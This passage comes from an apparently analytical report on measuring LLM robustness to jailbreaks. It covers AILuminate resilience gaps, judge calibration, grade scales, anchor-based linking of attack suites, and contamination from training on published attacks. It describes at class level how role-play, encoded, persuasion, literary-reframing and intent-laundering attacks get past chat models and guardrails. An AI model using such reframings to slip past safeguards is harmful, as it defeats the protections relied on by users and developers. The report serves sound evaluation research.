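The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight count equally, the average for the five large ones must be:

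(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5 points

By this measure, the attacks made the small models much less safe but on average did not change the safety of the large ones. The overall average of 7.57 points describes neither group well, and it depends on how many models of each size were tested. MLCommons had planned to test five of each but lost two of its ten chosen models when a hosting company changed its catalogue. With five of each and the same average for each size, the overall average would have been about 10 points.

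The small models' average gap of 21 points is close to the 19.8 from version 0.5, but it also doesn't show that nothing has improved since then, because it comes from three models tested on different seeds, with different attacks and another judge. Even the contrast between small and large models is fragile. Google's Gemma 4 31B is right at the boundary and counts as large. Its gap was negative, so if MLCommons had classed it as small, the small models' average would have fallen below 16 points.

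The small models' average also includes the Qwen model that MLCommons should have left out because one of the attacks used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts. The panel included a compressed version of the same model, which the hosting company calls Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. MLCommons noticed the overlap only after the test had run, and kept both the model and the attack.

Maple and colleagues calculate how much that attack could have raised R, the share of Qwen's attacked responses that the judge found unsafe. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the attacked responses, so removing it could lower R by at most (1 − R) ÷ 10. For example, an R of 40% could fall to 34%, which would take 2 points off the small models' average gap. The researchers conclude that Qwen's grade wouldn't change.

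The limit covers only the attack that Qwen helped to write. MLCommons also used Qwen as one of the three development models when choosing the settings for all the attacks, and nobody has estimated the effect. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to compare the models' weights with a list of those used in building the test, so that it can detect a match even when the product names differ.

### Why did three models do better under attack?

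Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all had negative gaps, meaning they gave a smaller share of unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. None of the 39 text models in version 0.5 did this. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say they can't decide between them from their data.

The models may have learned to recognise the attacks. A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak would score better under attack than when asked directly. This protects against attacks it recognises but may not help against new ones. Testers could check by applying the same attacks to harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. If the model refuses, it is reacting to the attack rather than the request. MLCommons may run a separate test for this in future.

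The judge may also have missed some harmful responses. A capable model may follow an encoded request and reply in the same code, and a judge that can't decode the reply may pass it as safe. A model could also misunderstand the transformed request and respond with something harmless, but this is less plausible and probably isn't the main reason here, because the small models should have had more trouble understanding the attacks, and their gaps were large.

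The judge could also have made the plain results look worse than they were. It helped screen the seeds, and only those with at least two responses it labeled unsafe were kept. Prompts whose safe responses it tended to mislabel as unsafe were therefore more likely to be kept. More of these false alarms on the plain seeds would reduce the gap, and could make a small gap negative.

A small gap in either direction could be due to chance. Each model received 264 plain seeds, so a model with a true unsafe rate of 11% could easily score between 7% and 15%. Using the same seeds in both conditions removes some of this noise, but a gap such as the 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B still isn't clearly different from zero.

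For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least, general robustness is a poor explanation for the negative gap. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the same model on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area, and one public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. The requests and attacks were different from those in the MLCommons benchmark, so both results can be correct. But a buyer who saw only the negative gap might wrongly think that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was hard to jailbreak.

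### Can grades be compared between versions?

MLCommons also turns each model's unsafe rate into a grade, using the same boundaries in versions 0.5 and 1.0. "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. The other grades depend on the model's unsafe rate divided by that of a reference model. A ratio of up to 0.5 is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor".

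So the same unsafe rate can lead to very different grades. The table compares a model with a 12% unsafe rate against four invented reference models.

| Reference model's unsafe rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 10% | 1.2 | Good |
| 6% | 2.0 | Fair |
| 4% | 3.0 | Poor |

A model can also improve and get a worse grade. If its unsafe rate falls from 12% to 10% while the reference model's falls from 10% to 6%, its grade drops from "Good" to "Fair".

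The reference model changed from a small open-weight model with good general performance in version 0.5 to the small model with the second-best result on plain seeds in version 1.0. There were only three small models, so this was the middle one. A different hosting catalogue could have produced a different reference and different grades for every model.

Relative grades make sense for a customer choosing between current models, and Goel and colleagues intend "Good" to mean competitive by the standards of the day. Within one version, models are graded against the same reference with and without attacks, so a drop from "Good" to "Fair" under attack reflects a higher unsafe rate. In version 0.5, 35 of the 39 text models dropped by at least one grade. But a trend in grades from one version to the next could come entirely from changes in the reference.

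The fixed threshold for "Excellent" avoids this problem, but an imperfect judge makes it nearly impossible to reach, and no model in version 0.5 did. One flagged response to the 264 plain seeds gives a rate of 0.38%, which is too high for the grade. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would have two or three flagged on average and would usually miss the grade.

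### How accurate was the judge?

On a calibration set of 859 human-labelled responses, the 1.0 judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer unsafe responses.

These error rates can't be right for the benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would give an unsafe rate of about 37.9% even if every response were safe, and any truly unsafe responses would push the rate higher. The actual rate under attack was 18.65%. Putting the numbers into the correction formula from the previous section gives a true unsafe rate of:

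(0.1865 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42

A rate of minus 42% is impossible. Even the most effective attack category, at 35.7%, is below the supposed false-alarm rate. Version 0.5 had the same problem, since its judge flagged 29.7% of safe responses in calibration but only 20.11% of all responses to plain seeds.

The most likely explanation is that the calibration responses were harder to judge. They came from 15 seeds under ten attacks, and perhaps included fewer outright refusals than the benchmark did. Refusals are easy to recognise, and the judge checks for them first. The calibration set also had no responses to two attacks that MLCommons added later, and most of its responses had a label from only one person.

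So nobody should use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's scores. As long as the judge is better than guessing, its false-alarm rate must have been below 18.65% under attack and below 11.08% on plain seeds. Both limits are well below 37.9%, but they don't show the scores are accurate. Small differences in the false-alarm rate can still change the result completely, as in the two invented cases below. Both assume the judge catches 83.6% of unsafe responses, as it did in calibration.

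| False alarms on plain seeds | False alarms under attack | True unsafe rate, plain | True unsafe rate, attacked | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 11.1% | 20.4% | 9.3 points |
| 2% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |

Both cases would produce exactly the figures that MLCommons published. In the second, the attacks barely work, and nearly all of the measured gap comes from a judge that makes more mistakes on strange responses. This case is plausible, since Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge. The truth could be either case or something quite different.

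They argue that the judge is stable enough for relative grades, because dividing by the reference model's score should remove some of the error that all models share. It does if the judge misses the same share of every model's unsafe responses. But false alarms add to every score, which pushes grades towards the middle even when the judge treats every model alike. Suppose a judge catches 84% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% would score about 11.5%, and a reference model with a true rate of 8% would score about 15.9%. The true ratio of 0.25 would be graded "Very Good", but the measured ratio of 0.72 would be graded "Good".

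MLCommons could settle much of this without rerunning the benchmark. It has kept all the responses, so people could label a random sample from each model, with and without attacks, to measure the judge's error rates on the responses that produced the scores. MLCommons plans a larger set of human labels and a new judge for version 1.1.

### When should the version number change?

MLCommons version numbers describe how mature the method is. Goel and colleagues explain that 0.5 releases are for testing the method and 1.0 releases for more reliable grades. Software developers, by contrast, often change the first number when a new version is incompatible with the old one. Benchmarks would be easier to read if their first number changed whenever the scores moved to a new scale.

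A new version of the benchmark needs a new scale unless testers can work out, from what they have saved, how the old models would have scored on it.

| What changes | What to do with old scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, attacks, attack settings or attempt budget | Start a new scale | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| New judge, or new definition of an unsafe response | Rescore the saved responses | 1.0 to 1.1 |
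| Some seeds, attacks or kinds of harm removed | Recalculate from the saved verdicts | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| New reference model or grade boundaries | Regrade from the saved rates | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| More models tested | Keep each model's score, and compare averages only over the same models | No change |

Old and new scales can sometimes be linked, but that takes extra test runs. Rescoring the old responses with the new judge takes less work and suits MLCommons well, because its attacks are static. The rescored figures should replace the old ones everywhere, since a chart showing last year's published score beside this year's would still compare scores from two different judges. If the testers have lost the old responses, they can't rescore them, so a change of judge alone requires a new scale.

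Under these rules, the planned version 1.1 should be called 2.0. Besides the new judge, MLCommons intends to draw its seeds from a private set of prompts, add attacks and change how it selects models. These changes may be improvements, but readers will take 1.1 for a small update and compare its scores with those from 1.0. The new seeds and attacks alone would make that comparison unreliable. Maple and colleagues describe 1.0 as a baseline for later versions, but it can serve as one only if MLCommons also runs some of the same models, or keeps some of the same material, in 1.1.

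A changelog should let an outsider apply the same rules. It should state how many seeds and attacks were added, kept and removed. Secret attacks can be listed under code names, so that readers can see which ones carried over without learning how they work. The changelog should also give the exact version of every model tested and every model used to build the attacks, which would have made the Qwen overlap easier to spot. It should include the judge's version, its definition of an unsafe response and its error rates on the benchmark's own responses. Finally, it should name the reference model, report its unsafe rate, and list any attacks the testers left out and why.

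Goel and colleagues already ask for much of this, including a manifest of the seeds, judge settings and grade boundaries for each version, but small slips are still easy to make. Their paper lists AILuminate 1.0 as the baseline for version 0.5, while the 0.7 paper, published four months later, lists AILuminate 1.1 for the same version.

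## How can scores from old and new attack suites be put on one scale?

Linking means putting scores from different versions of a test on one scale. It only works if some models were tested on both suites or some attacks appear in both. If last year's suite and this year's share neither, a lower attack success rate could come from safer models or weaker attacks, and there is no statistical way to determine which.

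### Rerunning old models on the new suite

The simplest method is to run last year's models on this year's suite, using the same settings and judge as for the new models. Testers don't need to know how strong the new attacks are, because they run the same attacks on every model.

This assumes that the old model is still the same system that ran last year and that researchers didn't use it to develop the new attacks. The result also covers only the new attacks, so testers should run the new model on the old suite as well.

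F5, a company that sells AI security products, retests older models for a monthly index that runs from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more secure model. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025), the company adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library each month. The July 2026 run, described in F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), covered 55 models, only 12 of them new. F5 Labs' August report (2026) gave new scores for several of the same models.

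| Model | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.08 | 97.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.54 | 97.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.58 | 74.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16.25 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | not yet tested | 45.20 |

In August, Grok 4.5 scored 25 points lower than Grok 4.3. F5 Labs could make this comparison only because it had rerun the older model. Comparing Grok 4.5's first score with Grok 4.3's July score would have shown a 29-point improvement instead.

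F5 Labs doesn't explain why the older models' scores rose so much. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) mentions earlier swings of more than 29 and 55 points, and notes that companies can update a model's filters or system prompt without changing its name. Such updates can't fully explain the rise, because the score of GLM-5.2 also rose by 28 points, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so its developer can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. A change in F5's attacks, scoring or test set-up is more likely. In November 2025, F5 Labs (2025) linked a lower score for GPT-5 to that month's attacks.

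The index is therefore more useful for comparing models within a month than for following one model over time. F5's description includes no method for linking scores from different months. The trend chart in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* is even harder to interpret, because each line shows a company's highest-scoring model in that month's top ten, so both the model and the attacks can change from month to month.

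### Keeping anchor attacks in both suites

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare this year's students with last year's, because they have to change the questions and can't retest last year's students. One solution is to repeat some questions. If this year's students do better on the repeated questions, they are probably stronger, and the board can account for that when it compares the two exams. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) uses a shared pre-test in this way to compare students who then took different exams.

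In a robustness test, the repeated questions are anchor attacks. The testers run the new model on both the anchors and the new attacks, and compare its result on the anchors with the old model's. They use the difference to predict how the old model would have done on the new attacks. Each anchor has to keep the same seed prompt, settings, attempt budget and judge.

In the invented example below, old model A is no longer available when the new attacks arrive.

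| Attack success rate (invented figures) | Anchor attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 50% | not run |
| New model B | 30% | 60% |

The calculation uses log-odds. The odds of a success are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On the anchors, A's log-odds are ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0 and B's are ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ −0.85, so A's are 0.85 higher. On the new attacks, B's log-odds are ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the difference between the models is the same for all attacks, A's log-odds on the new attacks would be about 0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25, or a success rate of about 78%. B is the more robust model, even though the headline success rate rose from 50% for A to 60% for B.

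Adding the 20-point difference on the anchors to B's 60% would give almost the same answer, 80%. But if B had failed on 90% of the new attacks, adding 20 points would give 110% for A, while the log-odds method would give about 95%.

The prediction is also less precise than it looks. With 100 anchors and 100 new attacks, and treating the three scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for A runs from about 63% to 88%. Anchors that almost always or almost never succeed are of little use, because both models get nearly the same score on them. Exam boards usually try to give the repeated questions a similar mix of topics and difficulty to the whole exam. The anchors in an attack suite need the same balance, since anchors that are all role-plays provide little information about how a model handles encoded requests.

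Anchors become less reliable when developers train on them. If B would have failed on 45% of the anchors without such training, instead of 30%, the true difference in log-odds is only 0.20. A's predicted failure rate on the new attacks then falls from 78% to about 65%, and B's advantage shrinks from 18 points to 5. The other 13 points came from training on the anchors but would have been mistaken for general progress.

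Testers can't observe the 45%, but they can check whether some anchors have become much less effective than the rest. If so, the developer may have patched them or trained on them, and the testers can recalculate the link without them. This won't work if all the anchors have leaked, so it is safer to keep some of them secret and replace a few in each version, before the whole set is out of date.

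Testers should also save the exact code and prompts, because a rebuilt attack may be a good test but isn't necessarily the same anchor. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers, along with the original code where it was available. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by a mean of only 0.26 percentage points, but that was partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical attack was off by 5.7 points in one direction or the other, and the largest errors were −16 and +20 points.

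### Chaining overlapping versions

Few attacks will stay useful for five or ten years. Statistical offices have the same problem with price indexes, because the goods people buy change. They can compare the prices of goods on sale in two consecutive years, then multiply the yearly changes to get a longer series, so they never have to compare a typewriter directly with a laptop.

Testers can chain attack suites in the same way when suites 1 and 2 share one set of anchors or models and suites 2 and 3 share another. They add the differences on the log-odds scale. If model B is 0.85 below model A on the first set of anchors, and model C is 0.40 below B on the second, then C is 1.25 below A, even though A and C were never tested on the same attack.

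Each link adds its own error. Random errors partly cancel, so four equally precise links have about twice the uncertainty of one, but errors in the same direction add up in full. In the example above, training on the anchors exaggerated the improvement by about 0.65. If this happened at each of four links, the attack success rate would appear to fall from 50% to 7% even if the models never became more robust. Testers can check for this by keeping one old model and running it on the newest suite every few versions. If the direct result differs clearly from the chained one, at least one link is wrong.

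Simple chains also assume that two versions differ by a constant amount. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this for a capability test from the research group METR, which scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. Seven models had scores on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. When one model scored twice as high as another on version 1.0, it scored about 2.3 times as high on version 1.1. Adding a constant to the logarithm of the old scores would therefore not have converted them correctly.

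The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven models. The slope of the line linking the two sets of scores was 1.206, with a confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean a constant difference between them. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant difference would require about 23 to 31 shared models, depending on the test. The latest version of the MLCommons benchmark had only eight. Testers with so few would do better to choose models that cover the whole range from weak to strong, because models with similar scores provide little information about the slope.

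Whether the difference between two tests looks constant can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 in log-odds and 1.31 in percentages. A slope near 1 means the difference is about the same for every model, so it looked constant only in log-odds. Testers should choose the scale before they see which one gives the better result.

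### Estimating attack strength and robustness together

Instead of making one link at a time, testers can analyse all the results together with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A common version gives each model a robustness θ and each attack a strength b. The chance that the model resists the attack is:

P(resists) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If the model's robustness, θ, equals the attack's strength, b, the chance is 50%. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the attack separates weaker models from stronger ones. The testers put their results in a table with one row per model and one column per attack, leaving blanks for combinations they haven't run. Software then finds the values of θ, a and b that best fit the results and uses the formula to predict the missing ones.

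The log-odds example is a special case in which every attack has the same discrimination. The prediction for A would be 89% instead of 78% if the new attacks had twice the discrimination of the anchors, and 70% if they had half.

Results for individual attacks also give a more accurate comparison than averages do. Suppose half the anchors are strong attacks that succeed against A 90% of the time, and half are weak attacks that succeed 10% of the time. If every attack's log-odds of success are 0.85 lower against B, the strong attacks succeed about 79% of the time and the weak ones about 5%, which averages to 42%. Applying the simple method to the averages of 50% and 42% would underestimate B's advantage by more than half.

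In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a similar formula to put AI capabilities on one scale. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula sets neither a zero point nor a unit, so they fixed one benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method needs enough overlap in the benchmarks models were tested on. If two groups of models shared no benchmarks, testers could shift all the values for one group up or down without changing how well the formula fits.

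Their scale ranks well-known models roughly as users would expect, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet. Estimates for new attack suites could have the same problem if nearly all the attacks succeed, or nearly all fail, against the reference models. An attack's strength also may not stay fixed for long, because a developer can patch a particular jailbreak in a week, whereas a maths problem stays equally hard unless it leaks into training data.

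Two groups have used item response theory on safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted it separately to six of them. On one, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The method can separate models with nearly the same percentage scores, but the differences near the top depend on a handful of failures, and so on whether the judge labelled those correctly.

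Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models on eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Within every benchmark, the most discriminating prompts were roughly ten times as discriminating as the least, so the assumption of equal discrimination in the log-odds example is unlikely to hold exactly. The estimates were also unstable. When the researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Statistical constraints on extreme values raised this to 76%. Estimates from a test with only ten models would be much less stable.

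Neither group linked an old attack suite to a new one, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so with jailbreak data. Similar statistical methods are already used for other purposes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) separates the effects of the target model and the prompt template in 20,812 attacks to study the instructions given to attackers. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates a weak system that faces mostly easy cyberattacks and a strong one that faces mostly hard ones, and finds that item response theory ranks them correctly where plain averages don't. However, real models may not follow the formula that the simulated systems were designed to follow.

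### Is there a single robustness scale?

Every method except rerunning assumes that the difference between two models carries over from one set of attacks to another. To see what can happen if it doesn't, suppose that half of the anchors in the same log-odds example are role-plays and half are encoded requests.

| Attack success rate (invented figures) | Role-play anchors | Encoded anchors | All anchors |
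|---|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| New model B | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The averages are still 50% and 30%, so the overall prediction for A is still 78%. But B is better only against role-plays. If the new attacks are all role-plays, the prediction for A should be 90%. If they are all encoded requests, it should be 60%, the same as B.

The gap between two real models can depend heavily on the type of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks using persuasion succeeded 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.42% on Fable 5, so the odds of success were almost 20 times as high on Fable 5.1. With an adaptive attack that searches through many versions of a prompt, the odds were less than twice as high. Using persuasion attacks as anchors would therefore give a very misleading prediction of the gap under the adaptive attack.

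Some attacks work better on models that are otherwise harder to break. For example, an encoded request fails on a model that can't decode it, but may succeed on a more capable model and fail again on one that decodes the request and recognises it as harmful. As models improve, the success rate first rises and then falls, but the formula allows it to move in only one direction. F5 Labs reports that an attack that gives the model a misleading ethical rule succeeded 44.8% of the time on the small Llama 3.1 8B and 89.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. Against another attack, which hides a harmful request in a story, Anthropic's models were the most resistant family and the Llama models were among the least resistant.

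The statistical models used for safety benchmarks can hide this problem. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. allow only positive discrimination, which means that a more robust model always has a better chance of resisting an attack. An attack that more robust models are less likely to resist would probably get a discrimination close to zero and look uninformative.

Testers can check whether a common scale works by calculating the log-odds difference between two models separately for each class of attack. If the differences vary by more than chance would explain, one number isn't enough to compare the models. For encoded attacks, testers should also ask each model to decode harmless messages in the same encoding, because a model that can't read the encoding shouldn't get credit for refusing.

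Psychologists use a more general check called differential item functioning, which tests whether a question is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the idea to model families. For an attack suite, testers could compare Claude and Qwen models with similar overall robustness and look for attacks that work unusually well on one family. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the standard version requires testers to match the groups on ability first. This is difficult when the ability scale is what they are trying to check.

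Testers can check the link more directly by hiding some results they already have, such as an old model's scores on a new class of attack, and predicting them from the rest. If the predictions are poor, the link will probably be poor for missing results too.

Scores from different attack suites may need more than one scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the differences in models' benchmark abilities and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. Those factors were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context, so the result doesn't show how many scales are needed for jailbreaks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), which is more relevant, reports that three components explained 89% of the variation in the success of 11 attacks on 65 models. But those models had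 undergone training to remove dangerous knowledge, and some attacks altered the models themselves.

Until there is better evidence on jailbreaks, testers should link scores separately for each class of attack and publish the results as a profile. A new class has no anchors, so testers can compare old and new models on it only by running the new attacks against both.

### Which old models can testers still run?

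Once a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it, but the company still can if it has kept the weights. So whenever a company announces an improvement on a new suite, it is reasonable to ask it to run its old models on that suite too.

Even a model that is still available may have changed. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a US government order prompted by a jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a retrained filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of tests. F5 Labs notes that the model's August score of 98.01 is for this revised version. A tester who used "Fable 5" as a fixed reference before and after the suspension would have been using two different systems.

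The instructions given to a model can affect its robustness score as much as its filters do. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that adding role prompts shared by users changed a 14% attack success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. Testers therefore need to decide whether they are tracking the model alone or the whole product.

Testers can also check whether a hosted model has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 selected prompts to each of 16 hosted models, saved the responses, and later sent the same prompts again. By matching the new responses to the old ones, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The other two entries appeared to be the same model under different names. If a model's response pattern changes, testers have reason not to treat it as a fixed reference, though they can't tell from the pattern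 what the company altered.

Open-weight models are better references because testers can keep the exact files and run them on their own computers, without a company's filters. Testers also have to save the software and settings, since these can change the responses. Costa recommends regularly retesting a panel of such models. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, none of the 35 open-weight ones had a result on METR's test, so evaluators would have to start including them.

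One reference model isn't enough, because its weaknesses may be unusual. A panel should include several model families and cover a wide range of robustness, which is easier than it used to be. In F5's July index, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 83.68, fourth among all models, while GLM-5.2 scored 46.58. The panel also needs new models from time to time, and the old ones should keep running for at least one version so that the results overlap.

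Researchers often develop attacks on open-weight models because they are cheap to run and easy to inspect, so new attacks may work especially well on a reference panel of open-weight models. Testers would then overestimate how strong those attacks are against other models, and a closed model that resisted them would look more robust than it is. Testers can reduce this bias by keeping the panel's models out of attack development and by retesting a few closed models for as long as they are available.

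## What happens to scores once models have been trained on published attacks?

Developers can train their models on any published attack, and doing so usually lowers that attack's success rate. The conclusions testers can draw about other attacks depend on what the model has learned.

The bookshop chatbot wouldn't name the murderer but gave the name away in a scene about two gossiping librarians. If its developer trains it to refuse that prompt, the chatbot may learn only the exact string and still write the scene when a customer asks for two barbers instead. It may learn the surface style and refuse any scene with gossip in it, even gossip about the weather. Or it may learn the underlying trick, which is to have fictional characters reveal what the chatbot itself must not. It then keeps the name out of every scene, letter and song, but may still give it to a customer who asks for it in cipher.

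| What the model learned | Success rate of the published attacks | Success rate of reworded versions | Success rate of new classes of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings | Falls | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
| Surface style | Falls | Falls if the rewording keeps the style | Hardly changes, unless the style is similar |
| Underlying trick | Falls | Falls | Falls only for attacks that use the same trick |

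The success rate of the published attacks falls in every row, so it can't show which kind of learning took place.

Keeping the training prompts out of the test only ensures that a model can't score well by memorising them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes training a chat model on 100 HarmBench requests, each paired with a reworded version from public collections of one automated attack's outputs. The model learns to refuse the reworded request as it would the plain one. The test uses 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. A good result would show that the model had learned more than the training prompts themselves, but it wouldn't show resistance to any other kind of attack.

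Another way to separate training and test data is to use injections that exploit different tools, as Google DeepMind did when it trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the team used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections and paired each with a response that ignores the planted instruction and does what the user asked. A model that had only learned to distrust one tool would do badly on the test injections. But a new tool doesn't make a new class of attack, and a model could still do well on this split by learning how these particular automated methods write injections.

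### Guardrails on unfamiliar prompts

Much of the evidence on contamination comes from guardrail models, which screen prompts before a chat model answers them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench and a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2022 and 2023. The other 145 were new, and most presented the request as business or research. A guardrail was right if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

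Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the novel ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell just 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

The gaps are hard to compare because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, but only 7% of the novel ones are. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% and 7%, a gap of more than 30 points unrelated to training. Young's totals give only a range for the number of harmful prompts each guardrail caught, because Young doesn't report results for the ten harmless novel prompts separately.

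| Guardrail | Reported gap | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful novel prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard's gap almost disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. Granite caught about half in both, as random guessing would, so its small gap is weak evidence that it generalises well. But Qwen3Guard's drop is about as large as Young reported.

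The novel prompts were probably harder, too. Young describes the public prompts as explicitly harmful, while the novel ones hide the harm in a plausible professional context. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's database. A guardrail that had never been trained on a public benchmark might well let that through. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination.

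Public prompts can still be hard. The guardrails had an average error rate of 57% on jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which had been online for years. On JailbreakBench, where the requests are worded plainly, the error rate was between 9% and 28%, depending on the category.

To separate difficulty from contamination, testers would need new prompts as difficult as the public ones. They could give writers the same instructions that produced the public prompts and test both sets on a guardrail trained before the public set appeared. If the older guardrail did equally well on both but Qwen3Guard did much worse on the new set, a difference in difficulty would be unlikely to explain the gap.

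*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The researchers measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. A small prompt-injection detector called protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on the researchers' own 50 prompts, which partly overlap with public data. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which the researchers call unseen, it scored 0.000. Their own detector, also called GuardNet, fell from 0.92 to 0.714.

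The result for protectai-v2, which Neves and colleagues take as evidence of memorisation, has a simpler explanation. The JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, with no attack applied, so they contain nothing for a detector of injected instructions to flag. JailbreakBench also belongs to Young's public group, so whether it counts as unseen depends on the detector's training data.

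GuardNet's own drop is also difficult to interpret. On a set that is half harmful, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667, so GuardNet's 0.714 is only slightly better, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. On the first set, it scored 0.77 with the default threshold for flagging a prompt, and the researchers raised that to 0.92 by trying other thresholds on the same 50 prompts. Choosing a threshold on the test prompts can inflate a score much as training on them can.

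### Chat models on unfamiliar wording

Chat models can also do much worse when familiar requests come in an unfamiliar form. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests from MLCommons's AILuminate as exercises in literary or philosophical interpretation. They tested 31 models from 11 companies. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. Rewritten requests succeeded 17% of the time against Anthropic's models, about 42% against OpenAI's and over 65% against those of several other companies.

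The rewriting adds an attack as well as removing the familiar wording, so the change in score doesn't measure contamination. A model that had never trained on AILuminate would probably also do worse on the rewritten requests. Still, nobody could have predicted the 55% from the 3.84%.

The results for Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are consistent with a model having learned to recognise known attacks. Kimi K2.6 had a negative resilience gap in the MLCommons benchmark, which uses known kinds of attack. In the test by Galisai and colleagues, Moonshot's models had the largest increase of any company, at 72.5 points. But the two tests used different requests and judges, and perhaps different versions of Kimi.

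*Intent Laundering* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of surface style. It removes the harmful-sounding wording from requests in HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench, while keeping their intent. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench and from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench. The refusals evidently depended heavily on wording. The models could have learned to refuse this wording from the benchmarks or from the many other openly harmful requests in their safety training.

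### Is training on known attacks a real defence?

Developers have good reason to train on published attacks, because attackers reuse them. For example, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model.

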